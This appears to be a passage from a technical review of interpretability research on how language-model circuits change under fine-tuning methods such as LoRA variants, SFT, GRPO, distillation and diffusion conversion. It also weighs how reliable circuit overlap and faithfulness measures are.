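Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the full model's behavior, including its errors. When Pythia gets 90% of its sums wrong, a faithful circuit therefore mostly produces wrong answers. Perhaps Pythia has learned only that 312 + 145 should be larger than 312 − 145, and it guesses a number of about the right size. A circuit that produced the same guesses would be faithful, and it could also be robust, because changing the numbers would not change how the model guesses.

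If Pythia is guessing before fine-tuning, the comparison before and after would be between a mechanism for guessing and one for adding. A large difference would be unsurprising, and it would not mean that fine-tuning had rewired an existing addition mechanism. Alternatively, Pythia may already add correctly in its middle layers but often fail to get the result to the output. Fine-tuning could then repair the last step and preserve the rest. Faithfulness could be high in either case, so a high score would not show which explanation is correct.

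The comparison with a randomly initialised model shows that pretraining gave Pythia stable ways of responding to arithmetic prompts, but not that these compute the answer. A better approach would be to find the base model's circuit using only the problems that model solves, then test whether the same components still carry information about the numbers and the operation after fine-tuning. This would also need a control for lucky guesses in the ranges where the base model gets few answers right.

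### Giving more capacity to the layers that changed

Wang and colleagues also tried to use circuits to improve fine-tuning. Their method, CircuitLoRA, compares the circuits before and after an ordinary round of fine-tuning and selects the five layers whose edge scores changed most. It then trains with a LoRA rank of 32 in those layers and 8 in the others, so the selected layers can change in more ways.

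Across the five tasks, including all five number ranges for addition and subtraction, CircuitLoRA was on average 2.46 percentage points more accurate than standard LoRA with a rank of 16, which has slightly more trainable parameters. The gain was 8.8 points for sequences but zero for addition and subtraction up to 400. When CircuitLoRA used ranks of 64 and 32, its average gain over LoRA with a rank of 32 was only about 1.2 points. A control that gave the higher rank to five random layers was on average less accurate than CircuitLoRA, by 4.0 points with the smaller ranks and 2.4 points with the larger ones.

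The control suggests that the choice of layers matters, but CircuitLoRA also usually trained the selected layers at a different learning rate. For sequences, where it gained the most, that rate was 6 × 10⁻⁴, twice the rate for standard LoRA. The paper lists no separate learning rates for the random control, so some of CircuitLoRA's advantage could come from the learning rate. Wang and colleagues also used the same held-out problems to find the circuits and to measure accuracy, which may have favoured CircuitLoRA slightly.

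Even a clear gain from CircuitLoRA would be weak evidence about mechanism, because middle layers might benefit from a higher rank on almost any task, whether or not they contain the relevant circuit. The control could rule this out by giving the higher rank to layers selected from the circuit for an unrelated task. CircuitLoRA also needs the circuit from an already fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show that the base model's circuit predicts where fine-tuning will change the model.

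Wang and colleagues' experiment with two-step problems such as "(61 − 45) * 45 =" comes closer to prediction. Pythia solved only 0.9% of these before fine-tuning. They combined the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, and used the combined circuit to select layers. Accuracy rose to 65.5%, compared with 67.2% using the circuit for the two-step task itself, 62.3% using random layers and 61.1% with standard LoRA. Of the combined circuit's top 100 edges, 69 were also in the top 100 for the two-step task. The overlaps between separate arithmetic tasks were lower, but a better control would compare each separate circuit with the two-step one, because either might match it nearly as well as the combination does.

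### Choosing ranks from the base model alone

*IFCLoRA* (Zhang, Liu and Cheng, 2026) sets the rank of each LoRA addition before any fine-tuning. The method runs the base model on 128 examples from the task and removes the output of one attention matrix at a time. It measures how much each removal changes the outputs of the next 15 matrices and uses these changes as edge weights in a graph. A matrix scores highly if the input strongly influences it and it strongly influences the output. After a small adjustment for gradients, matrices with higher scores get higher ranks, from 2 to 32 with an average of 8. IFCLoRA also uses the measured changes to choose the directions in which each LoRA addition initially writes.

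The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA, equal ranks | 67.78% | 42.08% |
| IFCLoRA's ranks, shuffled among matrices | 68.84% | 46.37% |
| IFCLoRA's ranks in their proper places | 71.14% | 51.66% |
| Full IFCLoRA, with chosen starting directions | 72.53% | 55.62% |
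| GoRA, which sets ranks from gradients | 72.23% | 54.18% |

The full method beats standard LoRA by 4.75 and 13.54 percentage points. The shuffled ranks are a good control because they keep the same set of ranks and change only which matrix gets which. Assigning the ranks to their intended matrices adds 2.30 and 5.29 points over shuffling them, so the base model evidently contains some useful information about where to train.

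That information doesn't have to come from a circuit. GoRA does almost as well using gradients, which measure where changing a weight would reduce the loss. IFCLoRA also counts any change in a later matrix's output as influence, even if it has no effect on the answer. The graph leaves out the MLPs, and Zhang and colleagues call the score a heuristic rather than a full causal account. They did not compare the high-ranked matrices with a circuit from the fine-tuned model, so their results show that the ranks help training but not that they predict the final mechanism.

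### Comparing base-model predictions with the fine-tuned circuit

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning. They measured change by summing the differences in every edge's effect, which avoids setting a cut-off for which edges count as part of the circuit. Circuits changed less on tasks the base model had mastered, but they still changed substantially on a pronoun task where its accuracy was above 85%. Attention components changed more than MLPs. The measure would also rise if every edge kept its role and became stronger, so a high value can reflect amplification as well as rewiring.

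They then trained only 800 components, selected from the circuit Mistral-7B had before fine-tuning. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model but no better than training 800 components selected at random. Selecting them from the circuit of an already fine-tuned model did help. These runs also trained the model to keep its performance on a second task, and arithmetic accuracy did not rise above its starting level with the base model's circuit, the random selection or full training, so they are a poor test of how a model learns something new.

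Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested this more directly in *Beyond Static Interpretability*. They ranked the components of Mistral-7B by estimated effect on a task, fully fine-tuned the model, and ranked them again. The table shows the percentage of the fine-tuned model's top 50 components that each method identified. The "short training run" uses 1% of the data and 1% of the usual learning rate.

| Task | Base model | After a short training run | Forecast |
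|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (repeating an earlier pattern) | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Gendered pronouns | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Indirect object | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Function documentation | 24% | 22% | 28% |

Ranking components in the base model found only 9 to 12 of the 50 components. For individual neurons, the overlap was 20% to 26%. The base model's ranking is a weak predictor but much better than chance, since two random sets of 50 from the model's more than 2,000 components would share about one. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that locating a mechanism in the base model doesn't predict how it will shift is therefore too strong.

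The overlap may also make the shift look larger than it is. Without a second fine-tuned model trained with a different random seed, it is unclear how much agreement even a perfect forecast could achieve. The top ten components account for nearly 90% of the total effect in the forecasts, so counting all 50 equally gives a lot of weight to components that have little effect.

The result also weakens the idea that mechanisms shift only when the base model does a task badly. Chen and colleagues describe the base model's starting accuracy as relatively high on the pronoun, indirect-object and documentation tasks, yet on all three its top components overlapped little with the fine-tuned model's.

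### Extrapolating from a short training run

The forecast in *Beyond Static Interpretability* starts from the weight change Δθ in the short training run and extends it K times further in the same direction. If E is a component's estimated effect and S is the rate at which E changes with the weights, the predicted effect after full fine-tuning is

E_after ≈ E_before + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

where θ is the base model's weights. The formula averages the rate of change at the two ends of the path and multiplies it by the distance. It assumes that training continues in roughly a straight line.

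The forecast identifies 28% to 36% of the top 50, which is better than the base model but still misses most of them. It also used some information from the model it was predicting, because Chen and colleagues chose the range of K for each task by checking which values best matched the fully fine-tuned model. Values from 10 to 80 worked for tasks with a starting accuracy near zero, while values below 10 worked best for tasks that started higher. This fits the idea that a model has to change more to learn something it can't do, though Δθ also varies between tasks.

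Even for the top-ranked components, the base model's effect, E_before, was at most a tenth of the term for the predicted change. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how training is expected to change the model and very little on the mechanism the model starts with.

Chen and colleagues also trained only the 20% of neurons that each method ranked highest. Arithmetic accuracy was 55.8% with the base model's ranking, 43.8% with a random selection and 98.8% with the forecast. Training all the weights gave only 15.7%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven options, so that training had evidently failed. Some of the gain from training fewer neurons may come from more stable training.

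The ranking from the short training run shows why accuracy after fine-tuning is little evidence about mechanism. It matched the fine-tuned model's top components no better than the base model's ranking did. The average overlap was 21% for both at the component level and slightly lower for neurons. Yet choosing neurons from it raised arithmetic accuracy from 55.8% to 87.2%. The comparison is indirect because the overlaps come from other tasks, but a method can apparently find good weights to train without finding the circuit the model will end up using.

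## How the training method affects which circuits survive

Fine-tuning methods differ in where their training text comes from. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Distillation is usually SFT on answers that a stronger model wrote, often with long step-by-step reasoning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

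A common RL method for mathematics is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same problem and gives answer i the weight

(Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where Rᵢ is its reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right. Each right answer then gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

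GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method, can only build on solutions that the model already sometimes finds, whereas distillation can train it on text it would never have written, so one would expect RL to preserve more of the old mechanism. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports such a contrast for "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Attempts to recover their performance from the base models' mechanisms were about 76% successful on average for RL-trained models, but only 11% for distilled ones.

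### Heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared how the methods affect attention heads in *Thinking Sparks!*. They further trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already fine-tuned for mathematics, with SFT or GRPO on the OpenR1-Math problems. They also ran GRPO on GSM8K and studied a distilled model from DeepSeek.

Each circuit was found by scoring edges with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5,000 and dropping those below a threshold. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the original model's circuit had 56 heads.

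| Further training | Heads not in the original circuit |
|---|---|
| Distillation | 32 |
| SFT on OpenR1-Math | 34 |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math | 19 |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 |

After distillation, the circuit still contained about two-thirds of its original heads and all of its original MLPs. It shared about 37 heads with the original circuit, whereas a random circuit of the same size (about 69 of the model's 336 heads) would share 11 or 12. Distillation therefore added to the original circuit more than it replaced it.

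Park and colleagues repeated the search every 100 training steps. Under SFT, about half of the new heads had appeared by step 100, and most stayed until the end. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as trial and error, with training keeping the heads that help. But some of the turnover may come from heads near the threshold for inclusion in the circuit. Searching twice at the same checkpoint, with different sampled answers, would show how much of the turnover is noise.

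SFT may also have added more heads because it changed the weights more. Its learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times that of the main GRPO run. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO added many heads to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after step 500 at a learning rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the result looked more like SFT. GRPO therefore does not always add only a few heads. Park and colleagues suggest that training had more to improve in Llama because it was weaker at mathematics.

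A more serious problem is that the models received different text. Each prompt ended with the first words of an answer in the style of the model under study, such as "To determine the molecular" for the original model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for a reasoning model. A head that responds to the reasoning model's opening would look new even if training had not changed it.

Park and colleagues also found that the prompt alone can substantially change a circuit. Qwen3-8B answers with or without a reasoning phase, depending on a marker in the prompt. Its circuit had many more heads with reasoning switched off, although the weights were the same. A useful control would be to give the original Qwen2.5-Math model the reasoning model's opening words and check whether the "new" heads appear there too.

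### Are the new heads really new?

Park and colleagues contrast their result with that of the entity-tracking study. They describe their reasoning heads as negligible in the base model but critical after training. To test whether the heads matter, they zero the outputs of roughly five to ten heads at a time. The table gives scores for the 1.5B models on AIME 2024 and on AMC, an easier competition.

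| Heads ablated | Distilled: AIME | Distilled: AMC | Original: AIME | Original: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.0 | 66.2 | 13.3 | 38.5 |
| reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 9.0 | 35.6 |
| heads from the original circuit only | 30.0 | 53.0 | 8.3 | 34.2 |
| heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 3.4 |

In the distilled model, removing the reasoning heads lowers the AMC score by 7 points, so they seem to contribute. But removing heads that distillation supposedly dropped from the circuit lowers it by 13 points, so those heads evidently still contribute too.

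The reasoning heads also seem to have mattered before distillation. When they are removed, the original model loses 8% of its AMC score and the distilled model loses 11%. On AIME, the original model loses a larger share of its score than the distilled model does, although the distilled model's drop amounts to only one problem. The 7B models don't support the claim either, since the distilled model's AIME score rose from 40.0 to 53.3 when Park and colleagues removed its reasoning heads.

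Setting a head's output to zero is also a crude test, as the collapse after removing the trivia heads shows. Park and colleagues first tried mean ablation in a pilot with sets of five heads. The distilled model's AMC score fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they ablated reasoning heads or original heads. They switched to zero ablation because mean ablation hardly distinguished the two groups, but the groups may be about equally important.

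Ablating about ten of the SFT heads reduced scores on AIME, AMC and the MATH benchmark to nearly zero, but the intact scores given for comparison are those of the original model. If Park and colleagues ablated the original model, the heads were already essential before SFT. If they ablated an SFT checkpoint, its intact score is missing. SFT also introduced more errors than it fixed, so the new heads can't explain an overall improvement.

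Park and colleagues scaled the outputs of the new GRPO heads inside the original model. Multiplying the outputs by 1.3 raised the MATH score from 56 to 60, but halving them raised it to 63. Both changes lowered the AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3. The heads therefore affected the original model, but these results don't show that GRPO improves mathematics by strengthening them.

Park and colleagues also used a measure that compares each head's share of the total edge scores before and after training:

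(share after − share before) / (share after + share before)

A rise from 1% to 3% scores 0.5 on this measure. But edges below the threshold count as zero, so a head that moves from just below it to just above scores almost 1, the same as a head that started from nothing. The measure therefore can't distinguish a new function from an old one that became slightly stronger. On the present evidence, "recruited" describes the heads better than "new", and some may only have been strengthened.

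*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) provides clearer evidence that RL can act through existing heads. It concerns models that skip their reasoning phase when the prompt contains an empty block where the reasoning would go. About 90% of heads gave this block less than 1% of their attention, while five to seven heads in each model gave it at least 10%. The original models moved towards reasoning when the 5% of heads that attended most to the block were prevented from attending to it. RL had shifted the models' behaviour through the same heads.

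### Circuit retention after SFT and RL

RL often causes less *catastrophic forgetting* (the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning) than SFT, possibly because it changes circuits less. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and with a variant of GRPO. Their "base" model was already instruction-tuned, so the study can't show what happened to circuits between pretraining and instruction tuning.

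Rojas Nunez and colleagues found the circuits by learning a mask over attention heads, much as DCM does, using chemistry questions in which they swapped the answer options, the molecule or the type of task. They then counted how many of the 297 heads in the base model's circuit were also in the other circuits.

Each circuit contains about half of the model's 576 heads, so chance overlap alone would keep about half of the base heads.

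| Model | Heads in circuit | Base heads kept | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 265 | 52% | 46.0% | 6 points |
| RL | 296 | 68% | 51.4% | 17 points |

The difference in overlap between SFT and RL shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 11 after subtracting the overlap expected by chance, because the RL circuit is larger. The RL circuit still shares about 202 heads, well above the 153 expected by chance (standard deviation 6). The SFT circuit shares about 154 heads against an expected 137, which would be unusual for a random draw but is a very small excess for a model fine-tuned from the same weights.

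SFT may have reorganised most of the circuit, or the search may be unstable, since many different masks might work about equally well when half of the heads are selected. Faithfulness doesn't settle this, because it was above 1 for all three circuits and Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report how well a random half of the heads would do. Repeating the search in the base model would help measure its stability. If two searches there agreed on only 70% of the heads, RL would have lost almost none of the circuit.

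According to the methods section, Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained the RL model from the SFT model, not directly from the base model. If so, RL must have restored at least 48 heads from the base model's circuit that were missing after SFT, rather than just preserving more of the circuit.

The paper's graph of circuit retention doesn't match this description. In the graph, both models start at 100%, and after one epoch SFT has kept 63.5% of the base heads and RL 69.8%. After the second epoch, SFT has kept 59.0% and RL 72.5%, while the text gives 52% and 68%. Both the graph and the text show RL keeping more heads than SFT, but the size of the effect and the starting point of the RL run are uncertain.

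SFT learned the science task faster than RL, so it might have changed the circuit more because it learned more. Rojas Nunez and colleagues therefore compared models within bands of similar science scores. At low scores, SFT and RL had kept similar shares of the base circuit. Among models scoring above 65%, RL had kept 15.8 percentage points more. This gap is therefore less likely to be due to differences in how much the models learned, although the score bands are wide.

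Even a reliable difference in circuit survival between RL and SFT would be weak evidence about forgetting, because the circuits studied are for the kind of question the models were learning to answer, not for older abilities such as coding or common sense. Rojas Nunez and colleagues list six benchmarks for older abilities and say that RL retained more of those abilities, but don't give the scores. They also report that the RL model's output probabilities had moved further from the base model's than the SFT model's had. A model can therefore share more heads with its base and still behave less like it, at least by that measure.

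### Stronger connections after reinforcement learning

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured connections across the whole network instead of selecting a circuit. They compared four 7B models, all of which had already been through SFT or distillation, before and after further training. Two were trained with GRPO, one with an older RL method called PPO, and one with DPO. DPO learns from stored pairs of answers, whereas GRPO and PPO learn from answers the model writes during training.

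The nodes are whole attention layers and MLPs, so the results say nothing about individual heads. For each edge, Zhang and colleagues estimated from gradients how much removing it would change the loss on the model's own answer. They used 100 questions per dataset, all of which both versions of a model answered correctly at similar length. From the edge scores they calculated:

- *Activation intensity*, the average size of the scores. (Despite the name, it measures an edge's estimated effect, not the size of an activation.)
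- *Information complexity*, the entropy of the scores' distribution, which is higher when the scores are more varied.
- *Kurtosis*, which is high when a few edges have much larger scores than the rest.

The table shows results on GSM8K, using the first half of a typical answer. The distilled model's results use only the first tenth because its answers needed too much memory.

| Starting model | Method | Accuracy | Intensity | Entropy | Kurtosis |
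|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 82.1% → 87.9% | +13% | 0.14 → 0.32 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral | PPO | 78.2% → 84.2% | +20% | 0.17 → 0.27 | 316 → 218 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | GRPO | 90.3% → 93.4% | +15% | 0.16 → 0.26 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 92.2% → 92.0% | −1% | 0.11 → 0.13 | 781 → 673 |

The pattern is less clear in other results. On College Math, DeepSeek-Math's intensity fell slightly at three of the four answer lengths and rose by only 2% at the longest. Mistral's entropy fell and its kurtosis rose when Zhang and colleagues used only the first 3% of an answer.

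Higher intensity is consistent with RL amplifying an existing circuit, but the average would also rise if other edges with slightly larger effects replaced the original ones. The fall in kurtosis is more informative because multiplying every score by the same number would leave kurtosis unchanged. RL must therefore have done more than strengthen all the edges equally. The effects became more evenly spread, possibly because weaker edges gained more. As in Park and colleagues' study, though, each model read its own answers, so some of the difference may come from the text.

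DPO's small change on GSM8K is unsurprising, since accuracy didn't improve there. But on MATH, DPO raised accuracy from 75.7% to 82.6% while intensity fell by 4% at the longest answer length available, so a model can improve without the increase in intensity found after GRPO and PPO. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites two other results in which DPO left existing mechanisms in place. In one, SFT and DPO improved the model's use of information from the prompt largely by reusing mechanisms the starting model already had. In the other, DPO bypassed an ability from pretraining without removing it.

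Zhang and colleagues argue that sampling answers during training causes the internal changes, and that these changes improve performance. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K at two sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are. Intensity rose more at 0.6, where accuracy reached 51.2%, than at 1.0, where accuracy stalled at around 36.5%. This doesn't show that stronger edges caused the improvement, because temperature could affect both edge strength and accuracy. A model that learned less for any reason would probably also change less inside. To test the claim, they would have to weaken the strengthened edges in the trained model and see whether the gain disappeared.

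### From predicting the next word to filling in blanks

SFT and RL leave a model predicting one token after another. Converting it into a *masked diffusion model* is a larger change. Such a model starts with blanks and fills them in over one or more steps, using the text on both sides. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with the models they came from, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

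Kong and colleagues used four tasks. The indirect-object and greater-than tasks depend mainly on earlier text. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, so an early choice has to suit the rest of the calculation. In semantic infilling, the model supplies a missing phrase that must fit the text before and after it. For each pair of models, the researchers chose 500 examples that both models solved and kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores in each model.

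The table converts their overlap measure into the approximate number of shared edges. "Depth" is the average layer of the circuit's components, weighted by their edge scores.

| Task | Models | Accuracy | Shared edges | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen → Dream | 95.6% → 90.2% | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 97.2% → 87.6% | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen → Dream | 96.2% → 91.8% | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
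| | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 94.3% → 83.2% | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen → Dream | 23.6% → 47.7% | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 25.3% → 32.2% | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen → Dream | 63.2% → 75.3% | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 64.0% → 69.5% | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

These models have roughly a million possible edges, so two random sets of 1,000 would share about one, and every overlap is above that level. The indirect-object circuit survived best, keeping many of its edges and changing little in depth. Ablating the shared edges cut accuracy on this task to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. This suggests that the inherited edges still matter, though a fairer control would use unshared edges with equally high scores.

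For Countdown, almost none of Qwen's strongest edges remained among the strongest in Dream, the diffusion model, and the circuit moved to much earlier layers. Kong and colleagues ablated Dream's most important components in layers 2 to 8, which reduced Countdown accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%. Ablating random or later components left accuracy at 89.4%. But they don't report the same ablation in Qwen, whose early layers might be just as necessary.

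Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps old circuits where left-to-right processing still suits the task and reorganises them where the model has to consider the whole sequence. The shared edges don't fit this division well, since Dream kept more of Qwen's edges for infilling than for the indirect-object task. The change in depth fits better, but for infilling it depends on the number of filling-in steps. Qwen's circuit moved about 10 layers earlier in the main experiment, which used three steps, but only about 3 layers earlier with two or four steps. The 3-layer shift is smaller than the shift for greater-than, which Kong and colleagues group with the preserved tasks.

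Countdown is therefore the main evidence for reorganisation, but it is also the task the original models did worst on. Either their low accuracy or the need to plan ahead could explain the change. A task that requires the whole sequence but that the original model already does well could separate the two explanations. The conversion also changed the training data and let tokens attend to later text, so Kong and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the training objective alone.

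The amount of reuse is uncertain even for the indirect-object task. When the names were corrupted in a different way, Qwen and Dream shared about 561 edges instead of 324. For LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA, the published lists of the 30 strongest edges have 20 in common, which suggests that the core of the circuit survived. But the paper's overlap scores imply that at most about 11 of the top 50 edges are shared, which conflicts with those lists.

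The surviving components may also work differently. Kong and colleagues passed each important component's output through the unembedding matrix to see which words it most resembled. The original models, Qwen and LLaMA, had a few components that strongly singled out people's names. These models scored about 0.9 on a measure of this selectivity, while Dream scored 0.31 and DiffuLLaMA 0.05. Information about names seems to have spread over more components in Dream and DiffuLLaMA, even where they kept some of the original connections. Patching would be needed to establish that the components' roles had changed, because this test shows only which words their outputs resemble.

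## How reliable before-and-after circuit comparisons are

Kong and colleagues compared the indirect-object circuits of Qwen and Dream, and the overlap they found depended heavily on how they corrupted the names, although the models were the same. A circuit is an estimate that depends on the prompts and the search method as well as the model. Two searches of one unchanged model will usually give somewhat different circuits, so a before-and-after difference is evidence of change only if it is larger than the difference between two such searches.

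Circuits for unrelated tasks may overlap much more than random circuits would, because some components contribute to almost everything a model does. If a task's circuits before and after fine-tuning are no more alike than the circuits for two unrelated tasks, their overlap is little evidence that the task's own mechanism survived, even if it is above chance.

### Searching the same model twice

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits vary when the model stays fixed. They searched GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the indirect-object circuit, the greater-than circuit, and the circuit that continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". In one test, they repeated the search 100 times, each time on prompts drawn at random from the original dataset, with some appearing several times and others not at all.

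The circuits from these resampled datasets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561, so two circuits of the same size would share about 72% of their edges. This would be a turnover of 56% without any training, by the measure Wang, Hu and colleagues used for Pythia, which counts both added and deleted edges.

With newly generated or paraphrased prompts, the similarity was about 0.80, or 88% to 89% of edges shared. Oddly, new prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did, even though new prompts also add sampling noise.

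The 0.561 similarity may be too low for larger circuits. When Méloux and colleagues compared search settings in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits had only 3 to 33 edges, so a few borderline edges could change the similarity a lot. The indirect-object circuits were also poor explanations of the model, disagreeing with it on at least 69% of prompts. The greater-than circuits matched the model better but still varied between settings. Two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that each disagreed with the model on about a fifth of prompts but shared only three edges.

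Much of this variation comes from differences between individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, the effect of patching an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. For EAP's gradient estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. Averaging over 100 prompts makes these errors ten times smaller, so the strongest edges should be fairly stable, but edges near the cut-off can easily move in or out of the circuit.

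Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity under resampling is above 0.8. They also found that instruction tuning hardly changed how stable Llama's circuits were. This shows that circuits were about equally hard to identify consistently in the base and instruction-tuned models, not that the two models had the same circuits.

The wording of the prompts can matter even more. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A comparison before and after fine-tuning therefore has to use the same text in both models, and Park and colleagues did not do this.

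### Circuits that recur across prompts and across tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether circuits are consistent within a task and specific to it. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B.

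For each of 1,000 prompts i, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores, Cᵢ. The task circuit S contains every component that appears in at least half of these sets. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's components that belong to the task circuit:

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

To measure specificity, they ablated the circuit for task A and recorded the drop in accuracy on A. They then subtracted the average drop on A caused by ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means ablating another task's circuit lowers accuracy on A about as much, on average, as ablating A's own.

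They did this for circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs, and for circuits of individual MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP changes the rules for passing gradients back through the network.

| Circuit | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
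| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts but barely specific to a task. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, so two circuits of the same size would share about 72% of their components. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

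This weakens the claim that a base model's circuit "also works" after fine-tuning. The circuit might work because it contains components that the model needs for any task, and fine-tuning is unlikely to remove those. A better test would also take the base model's circuits for other tasks and run them in the fine-tuned model on the same task. If they did nearly as well, that would show that general components survived, but not that the task's mechanism did.

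The problem is probably less serious for circuits made only of attention heads, such as those of Prakash and colleagues. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLPs and only three attention heads, although each circuit had roughly 30 to 45 heads. One of the three shared heads mainly attended to the token that marks the start of the text, which suggests a general role.

Gemma 2 2B is an extreme case because its addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLPs. Ablating that many MLPs probably breaks the model on every task, in which case a circuit this large could not look specific to one task. Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set of other components, matched for size and type, but in Gemma only two other MLPs were left to choose from. The low specificity in Gemma may therefore reflect how many MLPs the method selected more than how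 the model does addition.

Some components seemed specific to addition. Li and Subramani took the components that appeared in the circuit for every addition prompt and excluded those that also appeared in the circuit for every prompt of another task. Ablating the remaining components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Circuits differed more between scoring methods than between tasks. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a similarity of 0.23, less than half that of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Researchers who find the base circuit with one method and the fine-tuned circuit with another could mistake the difference between methods for rewiring.

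The consistency of circuits across prompts can also change with training. In OLMo-2-1B, components that appeared in the circuits of at least 95% of prompts made up 44% to 67% of a prompt's circuit early in pretraining, but at most 26% for most of the main run. A study should therefore repeat its circuit search in both the base and the fine-tuned model, because one may have a less stable circuit than the other.

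### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

A circuit can share most of its components with a working one and still fail because it lacks a single important edge. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, one circuit found by EAP contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found indirect-object circuit, yet its faithfulness was zero. A greater-than circuit with at least 90% node overlap recovered only 51% of the model's performance.

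The paper also compares circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small. The circuit for naming the country of a capital and the circuit for naming the category of a word had a node similarity of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories. One reason may be that the category circuit was much larger. The circuits for two versions of the greater-than task were about as similar, at 0.64, but each worked well on the other version.

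Faithfulness was near zero for most other pairs of tasks. This is encouraging for preservation studies because it suggests that general components usually can't do a task alone. Llama's circuit scores 0.73 in Goat, and a circuit for an unrelated task might well score close to zero there, but nobody has published that comparison.

The same asymmetry can arise between a base model and its fine-tuned version, so researchers should run each model's circuit in the other model. The two circuits should also be the same size, unlike those of Llama and Goat.

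### What replaces the rest of the model

A faithfulness score also depends on what the circuit receives from the ablated parts of the model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score can be used to tell which of two circuits of equal size is better. Starting with four published circuits and the known circuits of ten semi-synthetic models, they made alternatives by replacing part of a circuit, from one component up to 75% of it, with components from outside it.

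They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, using KL divergence. They replaced activations on the connections outside the circuit with activations from another prompt (resampling), averages or zeros. To decide which of two circuits was better, they counted how often each gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts, always with resampling. For the greater-than task, any valid year counted. The table gives the percentage of pairs of altered circuits in which the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness.

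| Published circuit | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

In the semi-synthetic models, the rate was 0.7% to 16.3% with resampling and 8.4% to 70.2% with zeros.

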